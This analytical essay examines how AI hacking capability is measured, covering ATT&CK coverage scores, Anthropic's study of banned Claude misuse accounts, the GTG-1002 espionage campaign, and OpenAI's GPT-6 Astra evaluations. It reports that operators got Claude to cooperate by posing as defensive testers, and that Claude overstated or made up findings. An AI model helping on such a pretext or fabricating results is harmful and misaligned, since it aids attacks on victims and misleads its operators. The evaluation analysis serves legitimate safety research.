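*Autonomous Adversary* (2026) cites CAIBench as evidence that performance on isolated tasks doesn't reliably indicate success at a whole attack. Isolated tasks miss how one step in an attack depends on another, which is partly why Irregular made *CyScenarioBench*. Adding more ATT&CK labels wouldn't fix this because, as Anthropic has pointed out, ATT&CK has no technique for an AI system that decides for itself what to do next and does it.

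### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts from whole attacks instead of catalog entries. The Google DeepMind team studied over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents, and chose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They then divided each type into stages and looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or skill. To find these, they used incident data from the security firm Mandiant and asked experts to estimate what each stage requires.

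The idea is that an AI model changes little if it makes an easy step easier, but could let many more people attack if it automates months of expert work. Accounting for difficulty in this way addresses a weakness of coverage percentages, which give a routine command the same weight as a difficult break-in.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the bottleneck skills with 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges. The model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. The paper also reports a success rate for each group of skills, but not the number of challenges in each group, so the fractions in the last column are a reconstruction. They fit the reported percentages and add up to 11 of 50.

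| Skill | Success rate | Probable count |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Developing malware | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Gathering information about the target | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting flaws | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

If these counts are right, one more success would have doubled the score for gathering information. The low score for exploiting flaws is more reliable, though it still comes from a small sample.

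The labels overlap in this framework as well. SQL injection appears under the exploitation stage, while Exploit Public-Facing Application, the ATT&CK technique that includes SQL injection, appears under an earlier stage called weaponization. The same break-in could count toward both stages.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly gave attackers more speed and scale, and did not yet enable breakthroughs. They propose measuring the time saved and the ability to repeat a task across many targets, which would test this directly. But the scores they report for Gemini are solve rates, which don't measure speed or scale, so support for that claim has to come from other evidence, such as their cases of real misuse.

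The judgment about breakthroughs applied to a model from December 2024, and both Google's models and the wider evidence have changed since then. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber capability in Google's safety framework, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. An earlier study by the research organization RAND found no statistically significant benefit from AI help for people attempting hacking tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026, AI agents had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

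### Whether a new method would show up

All three projects try to give models problems they haven't seen. 3CB's designers wrote original challenges and held back four of them, MITRE randomizes details, and Google DeepMind used private tasks. Models often do worse on unfamiliar problems. Milner and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent solved 14.4% of a well-known set of challenges but only 6.3% of those in live competitions, though the live ones may also have been harder.

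However, solving an unseen problem doesn't necessarily require a new method. A challenge designer normally has a solution in mind, and a model can pass by finding it. Passing then shows that the model can apply a known technique to an unfamiliar system. This is useful evidence that it can develop new procedures, and perhaps find new flaws, but weaker evidence that it can invent new techniques.

3CB goes further by giving the model a goal and letting it choose how to get there, which leaves room for a method the designers didn't expect. But the paper also says that a pass accurately reflects the ability to apply the labeled technique. These two aims conflict because a model that reaches the flag by another route gets credit for a technique it didn't use. A new method would look the same as the expected one in the results table, and someone would have to read the log to notice it.

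The log-reading system built by Milner and colleagues could help testers who want to find new attack methods. When a step matches no known technique, the system proposes a new label for people to check. They accept the label only after aligning it with an existing standard, so a new method could end up recorded as an unusual example of an old one. Testers could publish the steps that matched nothing at first, along with the reviewers' decisions.

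Models may also keep choosing the same kinds of attack when they have a free choice. Milner and colleagues describe CyBiasBench, a study of 630 sessions in which each of five agents concentrated on a few of ten attack families, however the researchers prompted it. A model that never tries anything unusual in an open-ended test may still be able to when a person directs it to.

Simulations such as CyberLayer are also limited because their designers must program how the network responds to each action, so a method they didn't think of might fail there even if it would work on a real system. Testing on real software avoids this problem. For example, Google DeepMind (2026) tested a specialized security model on flaws in Chrome that Google had not publicly disclosed, although the flaws may well have been of familiar types.

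Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is partly backward-looking because Rodriguez and colleagues chose attack types that were already common. But their hard tasks require a model to combine several insights, and they also examined why Gemini failed. It often used generic strategies or got stuck trying small variations of one idea. These failures are better evidence about originality than the solve rate is.

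### The case for tagging

Technique labels are still useful for finding gaps in testing that a list of puzzle scores wouldn't make obvious. Rodriguez and colleagues sorted tests by attack stage and noticed that AI testers paid a lot of attention to exploiting flaws but often overlooked evasion, persistence (keeping access to a system) and reconnaissance.

ATT&CK labels also help evaluators talk to defenders. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests whether AI models can find attacks in databases of 75,000 to 135,000 log records. Its 106 attack procedures cover 86 ATT&CK sub-techniques. If an attacking model passes a task for one of these sub-techniques and defensive models keep missing it, a security team knows to look at that sub-technique first. The team would still need to check that both tests used similar procedures.

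The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, recommends that companies use established frameworks such as ATT&CK to work out how someone could misuse a model, which is a more limited purpose than scoring. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also suggests linking each threat to specific tests and updating the list of threats continuously. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* calls for regular updates to the tests themselves.

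Updating from ATT&CK alone would be too slow for new methods, because MITRE normally waits for evidence that real attackers have used a method before adding it. The forum's advice partly avoids this delay. The forum tells companies to consult experts, and it suggests workshops and exercises to trace how new AI abilities could lead to new attacks.

The forum also lists the capability levels at which its members say they would need stronger safeguards. Nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major warning sign. A model can reach OpenAI's highest level by devising and carrying out "novel strategies" against hardened targets, which are systems with good, up-to-date protection. None of the listed levels is defined as a number of ATT&CK techniques.

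## Whether AI-assisted attackers who use more techniques pose more risk

The number of techniques could still be a useful warning sign. One way to find out is to check whether people who used AI for more hacking techniques were more dangerous.

Anthropic's June 2026 study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examined 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using Claude in malicious hacking. It found that the number of techniques actors used was a weak guide to their risk, and that which techniques they used was more informative.

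### What the study counted

The team chose the 832 accounts from those Anthropic had banned because it had enough detail to label what their users had done. For each account, the team summarized the activity, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, all of which fitted existing labels. They covered 482 different entries and all 14 tactics in the catalog at the time.

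Guru and colleagues call the 482 entries "techniques" in one place and "sub-techniques" in another. They can't all be parent techniques, because according to MITRE, even the next version of the catalog had only 299 parent techniques for company networks and mobile devices combined.

There are an average of 16.7 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques. Because these figures are so close, each observation probably represents one technique used by one actor, regardless of how many times the actor used it. Some labels describe what an actor had Claude write, which may differ from what the actor did to a victim. For example, 30.3% of the actors have the label Process Injection because they used AI to write code that runs inside another program.

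The study used version 18 of ATT&CK, although version 19 had come out five weeks before publication. Version 19 split Defense Evasion, the study's largest tactic, which 84.4% of the actors had used. According to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, it also reorganized Impair Defenses, a technique that about 55% of them had used. This is a minor problem for the main result, because version 18 was current when the study period ended and relabeling would probably do little to change which actors had used many techniques and which had used few.

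### How Anthropic scored risk

Anthropic gave each actor a score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the actor's bad intent is, technical skill, intelligence about the actor, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is |
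| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators |

Claude grades an actor's technical skill based on their prompts and use of tools. An actor gets the most interface points for using Anthropic's API or its coding agent, Claude Code, because both can automate actions.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues wanted a score that would still flag such cases. One of their examples is an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit. Suppose this user gets 0 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact. Adding the points gives 50, while multiplying them gives 0. Their other example is an actor with clearly malicious aims who has built working malware with Claude but has no known victim.

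Adding makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to look at first, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are "not predictions of whether an attack will be successful".

The study's correlations are with ARiES scores, which reflect how concerned Anthropic was about an actor's use of AI, not how much damage the actor did. Damage counts only toward the impact part of the score, which also includes harm that might have happened. An actor could in principle score 70 without any impact, while someone who caused enormous damage with little help from Claude might score much lower.

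### A correlation of 0.27

The correlation between the number of techniques an actor used and the actor's risk score was *r* = 0.27. A straight-line prediction from the count therefore accounts for about 7% of the variance in risk scores (*r*² = 0.073).

In practice, 7% is very little. Predicting each actor's risk score from the technique count would give a typical error only about 4% smaller than giving every actor the average score. If both measures followed a bell curve, guessing that the actor with more techniques has the higher risk score would be right for about 59% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

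The link is probably real, though. With 832 accounts, an ordinary 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.33, which excludes zero.

The true correlation could be stronger than 0.27 because both measures are noisy. If 70% of the variance in each reflected real differences between actors, the correlation without the noise would be about 0.39, and the technique count would account for 15% of the variance in risk. The true correlation could also be weaker, because investigators can find more techniques and more evidence of harm when a user has been active for months. That would produce a correlation even if using more techniques didn't itself add risk. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure, but the count isn't a good predictor under either correction.

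Technical skill was no more closely linked to risk than the number of techniques was. Guru and colleagues removed the skill grade from the risk score, so that skill would not be compared with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. Skill was not closely linked to the number of techniques either. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least-skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most-skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues say that using 16 techniques might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation five years ago, but that an ordinary banned user now uses that many with AI.

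About 80% of the actors misused Claude Code, and those who used only the chat interface had risk profiles statistically indistinguishable from the rest. This is a little surprising, since ARiES gives extra points for coding agents. Those points may be few, or other parts of the score may have offset them.

The number of techniques also did not reflect the change in risk over time. The median actor used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, while the share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% to 56.1%.

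Part of that rise may not reflect more dangerous behavior. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed. Newer Claude models could also have raised the scores, because ARiES gives points for how far the model can enable a harm. If many actors were just below the cutoff for medium risk, a small increase in scores would have moved a lot of them over it. Actors' behavior changed fairly modestly. For example, discovery of user accounts inside a network rose 8.9% and phishing fell 8.6%.

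### GTG-1002

The clearest case against counting techniques to judge risk is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and reported that November. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

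According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. They got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for security companies doing defensive tests.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, breaking in and exploring the network, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work.

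These are Anthropic's own estimates, and some outsiders doubted them. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* both covered the dispute. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

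The group mostly used free, publicly available security tools. Anthropic describes the group's custom work, which connected these tools to Claude, as "integration rather than novel capabilities".

Guru and colleagues mapped GTG-1002's campaign to ATT&CK and counted 30 techniques across 13 tactics. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk actors had similar profiles and several low-risk actors had used more than 30 techniques.

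Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration, or how the group's system chose, ordered and linked steps during the attack. This is plausible, but the score isn't enough to establish it. ARiES is a sum, so an actor can reach 100 only with full marks in all three parts. GTG-1002 therefore also got full marks for its intent, its skill and the consequences of its attacks, which included break-ins at government agencies. A group with the same aims and victims but a less autonomous system might have scored nearly as high. Only one case reached the maximum, which is too few to tell these explanations apart.

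Anthropic's later cases also count against treating autonomy as the main source of danger. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, describes autonomy and harm as "separate axes". In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step.

### Which techniques the riskier actors used

Most actors used Claude to prepare attacks, and far fewer used it inside a victim's network:

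| What actors used Claude for | Share of the 832 actors |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others in a network) | 6.5% |

The most common tactics appeared about equally often among the highest-risk and lowest-risk actors. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk. The 54 actors who used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 actors.

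Lateral movement is the strongest marker, but it isn't a good predictor for most accounts because it can't help rank the 778 actors who didn't use Claude for it. The gap in risk scores between the 54 who did and everyone else is about 10 points. With so few users, lateral movement could account for more of the variance than the technique count does only if the standard deviation of the risk scores were below about 9.5 points, which would be fairly narrow on a 100-point scale. A security team could reasonably use lateral movement to pick out a few accounts for a closer look, but it would need other information about the rest.

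Some of the 10-point gap may also come from how the score is calculated, because an actor already moving through a victim's network will probably get more impact points than one still writing malware. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before testing skill. A fair test of lateral movement would need a similar correction, such as comparing it with only the threat and vulnerability parts of the score.

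They also list techniques that were three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors as in the whole group, such as using remote services to log in to other machines. But fewer than 12 actors used Claude for this technique, so its ratio depends on very few people.

### Whether a weighted count would work better

These results suggest replacing the plain count with a weighted one:

*W* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*

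Here *xᵢ* is 1 if the actor used technique *i* and 0 otherwise, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that technique. In a plain count, every technique has a weight of 1.

Suppose preparation techniques get a weight of 1 and techniques used inside a victim's network get a weight of 5. One actor uses 20 preparation techniques, and another uses 8 plus 4 techniques inside the network. The plain count ranks the first actor higher, 20 to 12, but the weighted count ranks the second higher, 28 to 20. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the second actor probably poses more risk.

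The study's risk scores are a poor source for the weights. Using them may be circular, and 832 accounts are too few to estimate 482 separate weights reliably. It would be better to sort the techniques into a few groups and take the weights from elsewhere. One possible source is Google DeepMind's bottleneck study of how much time, effort and skill each stage of an attack requires. Anthropic could then test the weights by setting them on data from the first half of the year and checking whether they predict risk in the second half better than a plain count of techniques does.

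The weights would also go out of date. Anthropic says that the use of AI in the later stages of an attack is already becoming a less reliable sign of high risk, because more ordinary actors are doing it. It expected the scaffolding that attackers build around a model to stay a reliable sign for longer. But scaffolding may soon become less reliable too. Three months later, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of actor it investigated, and that anyone could download frameworks with much of the same scaffolding.

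A weighted count depends even more than a plain one on who assigns the labels. MITRE's page on the GTG-1002 campaign lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, while Anthropic counted 30 techniques. MITRE's list omits all three techniques that Guru and colleagues single out as signs of the group's hands-on work inside networks. Two of the three belong to the Lateral Movement tactic. MITRE's description of the campaign mentions lateral movement, but its list includes no technique from that tactic. An analyst who gave lateral movement a high weight and used MITRE's list would have missed the study's strongest marker in its most dangerous actor.

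Even with Anthropic's labels, a weighted count would probably have given GTG-1002 a score well below 100. Actors who used Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, so that technique alone explains only a small part of the group's score.

### From attackers to models

All 832 actors in the study used models from the same family, so the differences in their technique counts mostly reflect what they wanted to do and how they went about it. The correlation of *r* = 0.27 therefore can't show that a model's ATT&CK coverage score is uninformative.

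The study also records what people used Claude for, which can be far less than it is able to do. Only 6.5% of the actors used it for lateral movement, but this doesn't mean Claude was bad at it. Many actors may never have got that far into a network, or may have preferred other tools once they did, and Claude may have refused to help some of them. The data also come from generally available models, and by 2026 Anthropic had more capable ones under restricted access.

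Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, so the study omits attackers who run open-weight models on private machines, which skilled attackers have good reason to do. It also omits attackers who used Claude without Anthropic noticing. If either group tends to be more dangerous, the study includes too few high-risk actors, and the correlation among all AI-assisted attackers could be higher or lower than 0.27.

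The data are of little help in studying new attack methods. Verizon, an American telecom company, used 11 months of the same data in its 2026 report on data breaches. TechTarget reports that some actors used as many as 40 or 50 techniques, but that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon ones. The actors who used many techniques mostly used familiar ones.

A model's coverage could affect risk even if the number of techniques an attacker uses does not. Suppose an attack needs 16 techniques, the number the median actor used, and the attacker relies on the model for all of them. If a model can perform 95% of the catalog and the 16 techniques are a random draw from it, the chance that the model can perform all 16 is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. For a model that can perform 80%, the chance is about 3%. Real attackers can replace a missing technique or do that step themselves, so the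 chance of having every step covered would be higher with either model, and the gap between the two could be much smaller.

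## Testing whether a model can find new ways to attack

Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model's hacking ability is Critical, the highest level, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits (attacks that use a software flaw) for them, without human intervention. The second is that the model can devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

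A model could meet either condition with only a few ATT&CK techniques. If the tasks were easy enough, it could also pass one for every entry in the catalog without meeting either condition.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached that level and released the model two days later. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that an earlier model was rated one level lower, at High, although OpenAI had trained it to find zero-days and develop exploit chains. So a model can have some ability to find unknown flaws without being rated Critical.

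### A perfect score on known flaws

Part of the evidence on Astra comes from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. The model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Its task is to use the flaw to take control of the program.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides that job into 16 milestones, from reaching the flawed code to running code of the attacker's choice. One obstacle is V8's sandbox, which is meant to contain the damage if someone takes over part of the engine. Software checks each milestone, mostly with values that change from run to run, so a model can't pass by claiming success or repeating an answer it saw earlier.

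They tested nine models, with three attempts per flaw. These are the best results of four of them:

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 of 41 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview does moderately better than GPT-5.5 in the first column, but the difference is much larger in the last, so a tester who stopped at the first column would underestimate it. A technique label wouldn't distinguish between the columns.

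By September the benchmark was too easy. Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It did so even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw and gives full credit if the model runs its own code in any of them, and otherwise partial credit for the milestones it reached. Astra's 100% therefore means it ran its own code at least once for every flaw, while Sol's 78.5% may include a lot of partial credit. Epoch AI instead plots the average across attempts, so its figures for the same benchmark aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

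OpenAI also warns that Astra's score may be inflated because the model had seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to get full control. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* calls this impressive but weaker evidence of solving an unfamiliar problem. That seems right because Astra remembered the second flaw, though switching to another route would be useful to a real attacker.

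### Recent flaws and unknown ones

To avoid the memory problem, OpenAI built a newer version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI attributes Sol's score to the benchmark's 300-turn limit and reports that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's original score but about three and a half times the higher one, though Astra might also have scored higher with a looser limit.

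The two scores seem to count different things, so contamination probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%. The newer figure must be some kind of average, because 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8 flaws. Ten attempts at each flaw would fit all three scores. If Astra had a 39% chance on every attempt, its best-of-five score would be 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. The real figure would probably be lower, since some flaws are harder than others, and OpenAI says that some of the 20 may not allow a full exploit. Contamination could still explain part of the drop, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

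During this test of known flaws, Astra also happened to find two zero-days in V8 and used them in its exploits. This is better evidence of novelty than the 39% result.

Other tests would have marked such a result as a failure. On ExploitGym, the set of several hundred known flaws described earlier, OpenAI counts a success only if an AI judge confirms that the model exploited the intended flaw. The rule is meant to stop cheating and does make the score cleaner. But a model that couldn't exploit the assigned flaw and broke in through a zero-day instead would get no credit. Testers interested in new attacks should keep the rule and list these cases separately.

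OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges built around flaws in real software. Astra solved 10 and Sol solved 1. All but one of the flaws are zero-days, so the models are much less likely to have solved these challenges from memory.

The strongest results come from longer tests in which OpenAI's experts watched Astra attack real products. Astra got a goal, the source code, common research tools and web access, and could run up to 64 helper agents. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

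Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the other test, on a hardened operating system, Astra found several unknown flaws and used one to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

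Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests with the company's own FrontierCyber suite, in which a model gets a goal on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and Irregular doesn't plant a flaw. Astra reached the goal in 86 of 226 challenges, and Sol in 34. Not all 86 involved new flaws, because a known flaw is enough for some goals, but several did, including one in a widely used database and one in a browser's JavaScript engine. For the browser challenge, Irregular had switched off a protection that ordinary users have, so the exploit wouldn't have compromised a normal browser by itself.

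Astra had no success against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. It also solved none of the seven challenges in the top tier.

### Which condition Astra met

OpenAI doesn't say which condition Astra met, but it was almost certainly the exploit condition. Its plain-language explanation of the rating describes finding unknown flaws and exploiting them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, which closely matches that condition. The browser and operating system results are also evidence of this ability.

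The evidence for the word "many" is weak, because OpenAI's system card describes one browser and one operating system in this part of the testing, and Irregular's results on fully hardened targets are evidence against it. The two companies may have used different standards for "hardened", or given Astra different amounts of time and computing power. The rating is still sensible, since a developer that waited for a long list of compromised products before adding safeguards would be acting late.

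There is much less evidence for the strategy condition. A browser exploit, even one based on zero-days, is usually one step in an attack. To meet the strategy condition, a model would have to plan and complete a whole attack, and someone would have to judge that the plan was new. Irregular's tests in simulated networks involve longer attacks, and Astra completed nine of the ten at least once, but the tests measure whether a model finishes, not whether its approach is original.

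So Astra's Critical rating is good evidence that it can find and exploit new flaws in well-protected software, but it isn't evidence that Astra has invented a new kind of attack.

### HAWK

The result closest to a new kind of attack is in cryptography, where Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in the algorithms themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the model had already found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software the company tried, including several major cryptographic libraries. Those earlier flaws were mistakes programmers made in implementing sound algorithms.

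One of them is HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a website or piece of software is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to stay secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find, develop and check a better attack.

HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry and used it to build an attack.

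The attack halves HAWK's effective key size, so users would need keys twice as long for the same security, which would remove much of what made HAWK attractive. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no one at risk. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also reported the weakness. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published, according to PostQuantum.com.

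The Anthropic researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography. The researcher didn't supply the ideas and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of them. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another then found a way to make it work.

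The other main result is a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Full AES-128 scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and this attack works on a version with 7. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one of its type but still completely impractical.

Both methods build on earlier human work. The HAWK attack follows a route that mathematicians had already identified, and the AES attack improves on a long series of similar attacks. Human cryptographers mostly work this way too, and finding the symmetry was a real discovery. It is fair to call the HAWK result a new way to attack one scheme, but not a new way to attack lattice-based cryptography in general. Anthropic says the other candidates for the standard aren't affected.

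### How one entry absorbs any number of exploits

A new exploit method is a reusable way of turning flaws into control, and it falls between a new flaw and a new technique. A well-known example is return-oriented programming, which researchers described in 2007. It lets attackers assemble a harmful program from pieces of code already in memory to get around protections that block outside code.

The table classifies the main results and gives the ATT&CK entry an analyst would probably choose if a real intruder used the same attack.

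| Result | What is new | Likely ATT&CK entry |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's exploits for 41 known V8 flaws | At most the exploit code | Exploitation for Client Execution |
| Astra's two V8 zero-days | Two flaws, and their combination with others | Exploitation for Client Execution |
| Astra's browser attack | Several flaws and their combination | Exploitation for Client Execution, probably with Exploitation for Privilege Escalation |
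| Astra's operating system attack | The flaw | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation |
| Astra's database attack in Irregular's test | The flaw | Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK | A method of attack on one scheme | None yet |

Every row except the last fits an existing entry. None clearly shows a new exploit method, although there may be one among them. OpenAI is withholding product names and the workings of Astra's exploits because some systems may still lack patches. This is the right decision, but it means outsiders can't yet judge how original the exploits are. The few public details suggest familiar types of flaw. Irregular describes both its database flaw and its browser-engine flaw as memory corruption, which attackers have exploited for decades.

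The attack on HAWK has no ATT&CK entry because MITRE wants evidence that real attackers have used a method, and nobody could use this one while HAWK was not deployed. If software companies had adopted HAWK and an intruder had used the attack to sign malware as a genuine update, an analyst would probably have classified it under Subvert Trust Controls, with Code Signing as the sub-technique. ATT&CK already includes malware signed with stolen certificates. It describes what an intruder does with a signature, so a new mathematical way to forge one wouldn't necessarily need a new entry.

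The newest results show how many exploits a single ATT&CK entry can cover. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and validate exploitable flaws, according to *GPT-6 Cyber*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits for 166 with the same setup. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated highly severe.

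Suppose that all the Linux exploits belong under Exploitation for Privilege Escalation, as most flaws in the core of an operating system would. However many there are, they add only one of the catalog's 706 entries to a model's coverage:

| Exploits under this entry | Entries performed | Added coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 percentage points |
| 166 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1 | 0.14 percentage points |
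| 948 (GPT-6 Cyber) | 1 | 0.14 percentage points |

If the model had already passed one easy task with this label, the 948 exploits would add nothing.

The same exploit can also get two different labels. If an intruder uses Irregular's database flaw from the internet, the label is Exploit Public-Facing Application, but if the intruder is already inside the company's network and uses the flaw to reach the database server, the label is Exploitation of Remote Services. A model can therefore get credit for two entries in two tests with one exploit, although its ability hasn't changed.

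ATT&CK is still a reasonable catalog. A list with a separate entry for every exploit would have grown by hundreds of entries from this one test, and defenders couldn't have used it. Many steps after a break-in are also the same whichever flaw the intruder used. To classify the flaws themselves, testers can use the Common Weakness Enumeration, another MITRE catalog, which sorts software mistakes by type. A zero-day that fits none of its types would be much more surprising than another memory error.

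ExploitGym scores show the improvement that coverage misses. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, Astra 42.4% and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 30.4%, according to OpenAI. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days after GPT-6 Cyber came out. The original paper, *ExploitGym* (2026), comes from academic researchers who got feedback and model access from AI companies. Its results, such as Mythos Preview's 157 exploits, aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI used an updated version of the benchmark with fewer tasks and set no time limit for its own models. ExploitGym measures skill at exploiting known flaws, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show that a model can find new ones.

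### Choosing targets and ruling out memory

Recently disclosed flaws are convenient for testing whether a model can find new attacks, because testers know that each flaw is real and often know how serious it is. But the flaws soon go out of date as test material, so testers need a new set for each new model.

The alternative is to let the model look for unknown flaws in current software. Irregular makes this easier to score by counting goals instead of flaws. A model either reaches a goal such as "run your own code on this database server" or doesn't, so a score of 86 of 226 is meaningful even if nobody knows how many flaws the servers have. However, some goals may be impossible, which makes a failure hard to interpret.

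New designs still under public review are also good targets. HAWK is a useful example because experts reviewed it for two years, which gives some idea of how hard the problem was for people. Anthropic and several universities have built CryptanalysisBench, which packages many ciphers so that others can test models on them.

Choosing targets by date doesn't fully rule out memory. Astra had web access in the expert-led tests, so it could have read about a flaw that became public that week. Testers should save every page a model opens and have someone search for earlier reports of each flaw it finds. They should also read the logs, because in OpenAI's example the score counted a recalled flaw as an ordinary success. The software's maintainers can say whether they already knew about a flaw. SRE-Bench, which tests how well models work out what a program does without its source code, uses 19 programs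 that its makers wrote privately. This protects against memorized answers, but such programs may be easier to break than products that experts have attacked for years.

### Judging whether an attack is new

A working demonstration proves that an attack works, but only someone who knows what others have already done can tell whether it is new.

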